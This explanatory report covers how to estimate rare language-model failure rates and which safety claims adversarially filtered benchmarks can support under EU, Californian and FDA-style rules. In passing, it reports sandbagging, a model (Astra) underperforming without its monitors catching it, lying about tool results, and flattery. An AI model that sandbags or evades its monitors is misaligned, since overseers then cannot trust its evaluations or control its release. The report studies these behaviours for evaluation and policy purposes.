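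For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 2 in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.0045%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −20 and −10, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm. If the pattern continues, the logarithm is −5 (a probability of 0.7%) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −2.5 (8%) for the riskiest in 100,000, even though a small test would have produced only refusals.

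The forecast is sensitive to its starting points. If the logarithm at 1,000 queries had been −12 instead of −10, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 8% to 1.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

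Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding on a release. The method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

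To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

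The same paper forecasts the chance that at least one reply in a deployment will be harmful, which is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* gets a harmful reply and the product is over all queries. This can be high even if every *p*ᵢ is tiny. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, it is more than 99%.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The queries were also attempts to obtain dangerous information, so the results describe a risk from attackers. A developer could get closer to ordinary use by starting from a random sample of past conversations, as the researchers suggest.

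### Estimating the chance of a rare reply

Weighting also works on a model's replies to a single query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods including importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then reweights the results. The experiments used small models and artificial inputs, and covered only single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

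Angell, Singhal and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to full replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They first asked five open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when it gave 10,000 random replies to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with one reply per question missed a difference between the two models.

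Taking 10,000 replies to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead made an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and estimated the original model's risk as follows:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of replies, *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of reply *x*ᵢ under the original and unsafe versions. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of one.

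The condition is the same as for conversations, so the unsafe version must have some chance of writing every harmful reply that the original might write. Angell and colleagues ensured this by blending the two versions' predictions, or by letting the unsafe version start a reply and the original finish it. They used a tenth of the questions to choose the settings that gave the most precise estimates.

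The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies, and it could estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A set of 500 ordinary replies has only a 5% chance of including a failure that rare. The method also worked for false statements and for flattery (telling users what they want to hear), although the researchers tested each on only 20 leading questions and two models.

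The comparison left out questions for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies were harmful, so it provides little evidence about risks far below one in 10,000. For one question, the method estimated the risk for the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by ordinary sampling. The method may have missed the most likely ways for Phi-4 to fail.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the questions 25 times each without trying to trick the target model. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk of a harmful reply was about one in a million. When the question asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. That estimate may be too high because of regression to the mean, since the researchers picked the riskiest of 25 rewordings,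 but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings rated riskiest did produce harmful replies sooner.

An accurate risk estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic, and developers still need a good sample of prompts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the questions at random, so most of the 70% were closely related to questions in the 30%. This made the task easier than predicting the risks of questions new users will ask.

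The experiments covered only small open models answering single questions without long reasoning. Steering requires access to a model's weights, which developers of the leading commercial models have but outside testers usually don't. A developer could draw a weighted sample of conversations and use importance sampling to estimate the risk of each one. Angell and colleagues say that estimates for realistic, harmless prompts would be a valuable next step.

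*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a later paper by Pernice and Aranguri, reports a larger reduction in rollouts than importance sampling gave on one small model. Their method also needs a less safe version of the model, and it extrapolates a trend that may not hold elsewhere.

### Estimates without private conversations

Outside researchers can't draw a random sample from a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the failure rates observed after release.

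The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, being off by a factor of 2.44 means a forecast of about 4 or 24. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the higher failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first result is surprisingly good considering how old the conversations are. It gives an outsider a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare. The second is too weak to support a claim that one model is safer than another in a particular category.

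In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar comparison with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. With 100,000 conversations, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI's threshold for its 700,000 private conversations is nearly the same rate, but requires ten appearances.

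The largest errors were in six categories of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about a tool's results. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for most of that difference, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories, for which the average error was only 3.6. It is still plausible that errors were larger in these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

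If a company published what share of its traffic is coding, health advice, fiction and so on, outsiders could partly correct for this by weighting the WildChat conversations to match. Weighting can't make up for kinds of requests that are missing, though, and a 2023 chat collection has almost no long tasks in which a model edits files or runs programs.

A model's private reasoning also helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

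Public conversations, unlike private ones, let us compare models from different companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult safety tests. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

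This is the best evidence so far that a stress test can rank models in the same order as more ordinary requests do. The evidence is weaker than it looks because newer models tended to do better on both measures, so general improvement over time would produce much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that common faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, may affect Petri's overall scores more than the rare, serious failures it was built to find.

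## Which safety claims to regulators such scores can support

Developers of the most capable AI models must now show governments how they assess serious risks, and test scores are a large part of that evidence. Laws in the European Union, California and New York regulate how developers test their models or what they say about the results, but none addresses how developers select test items.

### What the laws and the EU code require

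Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article has no rule about what developers may conclude from the results.

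The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate in the test setting. A developer can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs, unbiased labels and test data kept out of training. A developer can show external validity by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from real conditions.

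Read strictly, external validity covers adversarial filtering, because a set of items that an earlier model failed differs greatly from ordinary use. But the examples given for external validity concern the test environment, so a developer could describe that environment in full and never mention dropping every item the earlier model passed.

Before releasing a model, each signatory to the EU's Code of Practice sends the AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, a description of the tests and how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only a summary, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

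The random samples are a good way to find faulty questions. If 24% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, five random items have a 75% chance of including at least one wrong key (1 − 0.76⁵), though an expert still has to recognise it. The samples can't reveal selection, because they come from the benchmark and not from ordinary use. Five conversations from Challenging Prompts would be real conversations, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether such conversations make up a tenth of the traffic or a thousandth.

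Benchmark scores also have a direct legal effect under the code. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and there is no other known reason to expect materially more risk. A low score therefore helps the developer, because a model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation.

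The code's legal weight is less clear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer who follows it also complies with the Act. But the code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

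The AI Office has few people to check developers' answers. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but 36 people still can't rebuild the history of every benchmark in every report, so they depend on what developers disclose.

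California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to resemble the Californian law and imposes similar duties.

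SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The rule would therefore usually not cover a misleading claim about how often a chatbot harasses people, but it would cover a misleading claim that a model can't help make a biological weapon. A developer that knew how filtering had lowered the score behind the second claim would find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

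The EU code has a similar emphasis. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists hateful and violent content only among the examples for developers to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

### A precedent from medical devices

Medical device regulators faced the problem of selected test cases well before AI regulators did. Some software marks suspicious spots on X-rays and other scans for a doctor to examine. Serious disease is rare among the people screened, so a study of ordinary patients would have to be very large. Manufacturers prefer to collect old scans and include extra ones that show disease or that doctors find hard to read.

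The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts both kinds of enrichment in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of this software. It calls a study enriched with difficult cases a "stress test", and encourages such tests because they provide information about important groups of patients and need fewer cases. But it warns that they bias the results. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but it isn't binding.

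The bias can exaggerate the device's benefit. Suppose the software raises the share of tumours that doctors find from 60% to 75% when the tumours are hard to see, and from 95% to 96% when they are easy. In a study where half the tumours are hard to see, the software appears to raise the overall detection rate by 8 percentage points. In a clinic where one in ten is hard to see, it raises the rate by 2.4 points.

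Enriching a study with diseased scans distorts other figures even more. Suppose software flags 90% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half the scans in a study show disease, 90% of the flags are right, but if 5 in every 1,000 patients have the disease, about 4% are. The guidance notes that correcting such a figure requires an estimate, from outside the study, of how common the disease is. The corresponding number for an AI benchmark is the selection share, which also has to come from outside the benchmark.

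Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers may add cases that are hard for doctors, such as scans with small polyps, as long as the device is meant for such patients. But the FDA advises against adding cases according to how the device itself performed on them. A benchmark made from a model's own failures selects cases this way. A benchmark made from an older model's failures has the same problem less directly, and the problem is worse the more closely the two models are related.

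Manufacturers often want to reuse test cases, and the FDA worries that they will tune their software to those cases, knowingly or not. It recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each is used, logging every access, and keeping the cases away from the software's developers. A manufacturer that reuses cases should report results for the old and new ones separately, since a gap between them would suggest tuning.

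A stress test can therefore help show that doctors do better with the device than without it, including on hard cases, but it can't by itself show how often they will be right in a clinic. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since these studies measure doctors using software for one narrow task. A language model has no comparable list of intended uses, so it is harder to say what an AI test set should represent, but both kinds of test need outside information about ordinary use.

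### "Failures in ordinary use are below a stated rate"

A developer can argue that the failure rate on selected items is an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. If the selected items are harder than ordinary requests, a model that fails on 2% of them should fail on less than 2% of other requests. The formula for the ordinary failure rate shows that this argument is valid for any selection share if the model fails no more often on the rest of ordinary use than on requests like the selected items (R_rest ≤ R_selected).

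The upper limit that such a score puts on a model's typical failure rate is usually too high to be useful. For example, OpenAI could have correctly told a regulator, based on GPT-5.4's score on Challenging Prompts, that fewer than 21% of the model's replies were harassing.

A ceiling near zero on the failure rate would be informative, but it is also the least trustworthy. GPT-5.4 failed none of the extremism prompts but still produced extremist replies in ordinary use. By the rule of three, passing all of 300 items shows only that the failure rate on such items is below about 1%. If the developer has repaired the model on those items, it may fail less often on them than elsewhere, and the benchmark failure rate would then no longer be a ceiling.

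A claim about how often a model fails in ordinary use needs a random or correctly weighted sample of that use. Dividing an adversarially filtered benchmark score by a fixed factor can't replace that sample. To support a failure rate below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations without a failure. The developer can then check the rate after release, when the EU code already commits it to monitoring the model, for example through user feedback and privacy-preserving logs.

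### "The new model is safer than the last one"

Selection seems to matter less when comparing two models, because both are tested on the same items with the same grader. If the new model fails less often, the improvement looks real even though neither failure rate is typical. The FDA's stress tests follow roughly this logic.

The argument holds only if the developer reruns the old model, the grader treats both models alike, and there are enough items to rule out chance. The items must also not be the old model's particular weak points, and the new model must not have trained on them. The largest assumption is that when scores change on the selected items, they change in the same direction elsewhere. For OpenAI's selected prompts, that held for only about half of the large changes.

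According to the GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in three of nine categories on Challenging Prompts and worse in six. OpenAI still concluded that the two models were on a par. That conclusion depends on its statement that most of the declines were not statistically significant.

One of the six declines was a grading problem. The failure rate for hate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%, but OpenAI investigated and found that the increase came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Investigating was good practice, but it would have been better to also check the conversations that the grader passed and to examine the categories that improved just as carefully.

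The extremism scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts. GPT-5.4 failed none of them and GPT-5.5 failed 7.5%. If there were 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three that GPT-5.4 passed. If two equally good models disagreed on three prompts, all three would favour the same model one time in four. If there were 200 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 15 that GPT-5.4 passed, and chance would produce a result that one-sided about once in 16,000 comparisons. Without the number of prompts, a regulator can't tell whether the 7.5% reflects noise or a serious decline.

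A narrower claim is easier to defend. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra is significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol "in higher-risk scenarios". That wording fits the evidence, which comes from challenging requests in real use and from people trying to break the model. OpenAI also makes the broader claim that Astra is better aligned, and supports it partly with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is the right kind of evidence for a broader claim, but it covers only coding by OpenAI's own staff.

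Scores on adversarially filtered items can support a claim that a new model is safer on requests like those that earlier models handled badly, if the more limited assumptions behind that claim hold. A claim that the model is safer in general also requires results from a sample of ordinary use.

### "The model withstands these known hard cases"

This claim needs no extrapolation to other requests, because the developer ran the cases and the model passed them. Software engineers call this regression testing. Each time they change a program, they rerun the tests for old bugs to make sure none has come back. OpenAI says it used regression tests to check Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and then ran new automated attacks.

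Reusing the same items, which worries the FDA, does less harm when the claim is only that known attacks no longer work. A regulator may want to know this even if the developer trained the model on those attacks. But the developer can't present the result as evidence of resistance to attacks in general.

The claim still requires a correct grader, a test of the same model version that the public gets, and repeated tries of each attack. Suppose a model resists 1,000 known attacks, each tried once. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries on average would almost certainly have failed its single try, but someone who repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Angell and colleagues found that small changes of wording can matter even more than repetition.

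Adversarially filtered items support this claim better than the other four. A developer should state the number of tries and whether it also tested reworded versions. With those details, the claim is useful to a regulator because attackers reuse methods that have worked before.

### "It passes hard cases, so it will pass ordinary ones"

We can often infer that a person who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones. A student who can solve differential equations can nearly always add fractions, so an examiner doesn't test fractions. If models were like that, a developer could skip testing easy requests without losing any information.

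Two premises would make the argument valid. The first is that the items hard for the filter model are also the hard ones for the new model. The second is that every kind of ordinary request has a counterpart in the test that is at least as hard. If both hold, the new model is no more likely to fail an ordinary request than to fail the matching test item.

Evidence from current models counts heavily against the first premise. Claude Fable 5.2 can answer most of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but it was not fully reliable on about a quarter of the easy question families in Humanity's First Exam. This would be surprising if models and people found the same questions hard. Phang and colleagues also found that the choice of filter model changed which models did well, which would be very unlikely if all models found the same items hard.

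Such scores also cannot support a claim that the test covered every important kind of case. The FDA uses the term "spectrum bias" when a study leaves out important groups of patients altogether. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did not cover deception, so a perfect score on them would not have revealed calculator hacking. A filter can also remove nearly all the questions on an essential skill, as in the railway example.

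A developer could try to prove the two premises for a particular model, but this would require testing the model on ordinary requests, which would make the inference unnecessary. Regulators should reject the claim in this form. Passing hard cases suggests that a model is capable, but it is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

### "It scores low on hard questions, so it lacks a dangerous capability"

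If a model can't answer hard questions about viruses, it probably can't guide someone through making a dangerous one. A developer can therefore offer a low score on such questions as evidence that the model is safe to release or needs fewer safeguards.

Filtering makes a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability riskier to accept than other safety claims. In a benchmark that counts harmful replies as failures, filtering makes the model look worse behaved than it is in ordinary use, which can raise a false alarm. But if the failures are wrong answers to technical questions, filtering makes the model look less capable than it is, and regulators may be falsely reassured about a dangerous capability.

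Suppose a laboratory writes 1,000 questions about the steps of making a biological weapon, and a model answers 900 of them correctly. The laboratory keeps only the 100 that the model missed, because they will distinguish better between future models. The next model answers 20 of those 100 correctly and can still answer the other 900. It scores 20% on the benchmark but can answer 92% of the original questions. A regulator should worry most about the discarded questions, since they cover the help that the model can already give.

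GPT-4o's score of zero on HealthBench Hard is unlikely to mislead anyone into thinking the model knows nothing about health. A regulator who saw only a model's score on the hard subset of a biology test could more easily make that kind of mistake, because they might not know how the model handles ordinary biology questions.

The claim needs at least four premises:

- **The answers are right.** Wrong keys lower the scores of capable models, as the Yale audit of physics benchmarks found.
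- **The questions are no harder than the dangerous task.** A model may fail questions at research level and still give a beginner the help they need.
- **The developer tried hard enough.** An attacker may give a model tools, retrain it, or ask again until an answer works.
- **The model did its best.** A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, also gets a low score.

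The EU code addresses the last two by requiring state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, at least as good as those of the relevant attackers, and methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging. The second requirement may be hard to meet. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform without being caught. This weakens any argument that a low score must reflect a model's real ability because monitors detected no sandbagging, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

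The code has no comparable provision on selection, which matters for its rule on models that are "similarly safe or safer". Suppose a new model and the reference model each solve 300 of 500 hacking tasks, and their successes are independent. If the developer builds the benchmark from the 200 tasks that the new model failed, the new model will score close to zero and the reference model about 60%. The new model would then easily meet the condition on scores. Using the reference model's failures instead is a much safer mistake, because the new model will wrongly look far more capable than the reference model and the developer will have to pay for an outside evaluation.

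A test that nearly every model fails has a similar effect. If both models score 2%, the new one has "scored no higher", even if it is much better at moderately difficult tasks. The code's other two conditions and its required safety margin provide some protection, but they depend on what the developer already knows or suspects.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed using safety benchmarks together with capability tests to select a smaller group of models for the most rigorous and costly evaluations. This would save the AI Office a lot of work, but the Centre acknowledges that the available safety benchmarks are still in development. A safety benchmark made of filtered questions could also miss the models that most need a closer look.

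A high score on hard questions is strong evidence that a model has a capability, because it is difficult to get right answers without it. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, so a developer who claims this also has to report results on easy and moderate questions, including those the filter removed.

### The developers' defence and the critics' reply

Developers can rightly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that the harms the laws emphasise are severe and rare, so a random sample of ordinary conversations will almost never contain them. If a single failure could help cause a mass poisoning, the average failure rate is irrelevant, and it makes sense to look for such failures where they are most likely. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing for the same reason.

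Developers can also reply that they disclose the selection. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that the error rates on Challenging Prompts are "not representative" of average traffic, and also gives an estimate for ordinary use. This is more useful than anything most other developers publish.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to how people use the scores. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish benchmarks used for research from those used to make decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. Researchers need a public test that shows where models can improve, while decision-makers need one that supports a conclusion about their own case and that they can understand without reading the technical documentation. A warning in a system card may be enough for researchers, but it often won't reach an official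 who sees the score in a summary or a news report.

The BenchRisk method rates how well a benchmark guards against misleading its users. Its developers examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead users, along with 196 measures to reduce the risk. Each problem gets a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Each measure that the benchmark's makers adopt lowers the severity, the likelihood or both. The risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed.

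Developers who can run a test as often as they like may tune their models to it, a problem with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts access, which cuts the likelihood of this by 70% and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. AILuminate therefore gets 0.56 points, while WinoGrande gets none because anyone can download it.

The table shows AILuminate and four benchmarks with filtered or otherwise hard items. A score of 100 means the makers have dealt with every known risk of that kind.

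| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28 | 53 | 24 | 65 | 44 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 43 | 59 | 68 | 34 | 42 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |

Longevity is low for nearly all 26 benchmarks, mostly because academics publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Comprehensiveness, or how much of its stated subject a benchmark covers, is also generally poor. Sixteen of the benchmarks have no safeguard against defining their task too broadly to cover properly. McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark could score well on comprehensiveness if its makers claimed only what its items cover. Many safety claims would also become supportable if they were narrowed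 in this way.

BenchRisk is more useful to regulators as a checklist than as a ranking. Its scores depend on judgement, and when five of the researchers rated one benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some of the researchers also helped to make AILuminate, the top-ranked benchmark. A good score doesn't rule out the effects of filtering either. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks, although its makers removed the items that a model could easily predict.

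As developers argue, stress tests are indispensable for finding severe failures and checking that repairs have worked. But critics are right that regulators can't work out a model's typical failure rate from a score labeled "not representative". The true rate could be ten or a thousand times lower, and on a capability test, the model could be much more dangerous than its score suggests.

### What a filing should disclose

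Developers already have most of the information that a regulator would need, and the EU code's requirement to describe how they conducted their evaluations is broad enough for the AI Office to ask for it. A filing that relies on selected items should disclose:

1. **The claim.** Which conclusion the score is meant to support, and for which users and uses.
2. **The candidates.** Where they came from, how many there were, and how many the models and the human reviewers each removed.
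3. **The filter.** Which models' failures decided what stayed, how many tries each had, and how those models are related to the ones being compared.
4. **The marking.** How many passes and how many failures people checked, and how many errors they found in each group.
5. **The counts.** The number of items and tries in every category, with margins of error for the differences between models.
6. **Earlier use.** Whether the developer trained on the items or tested on them repeatedly, with separate results for old and new items.
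7. **Ordinary use.** The failure rate on a random or correctly weighted sample, with its upper limit, or a plain statement that the developer has not measured it.
8. **The discarded questions.** For any claim that a model lacks a capability, its results on the easier questions that the filter removed, and how the developer tried to draw out its best performance.
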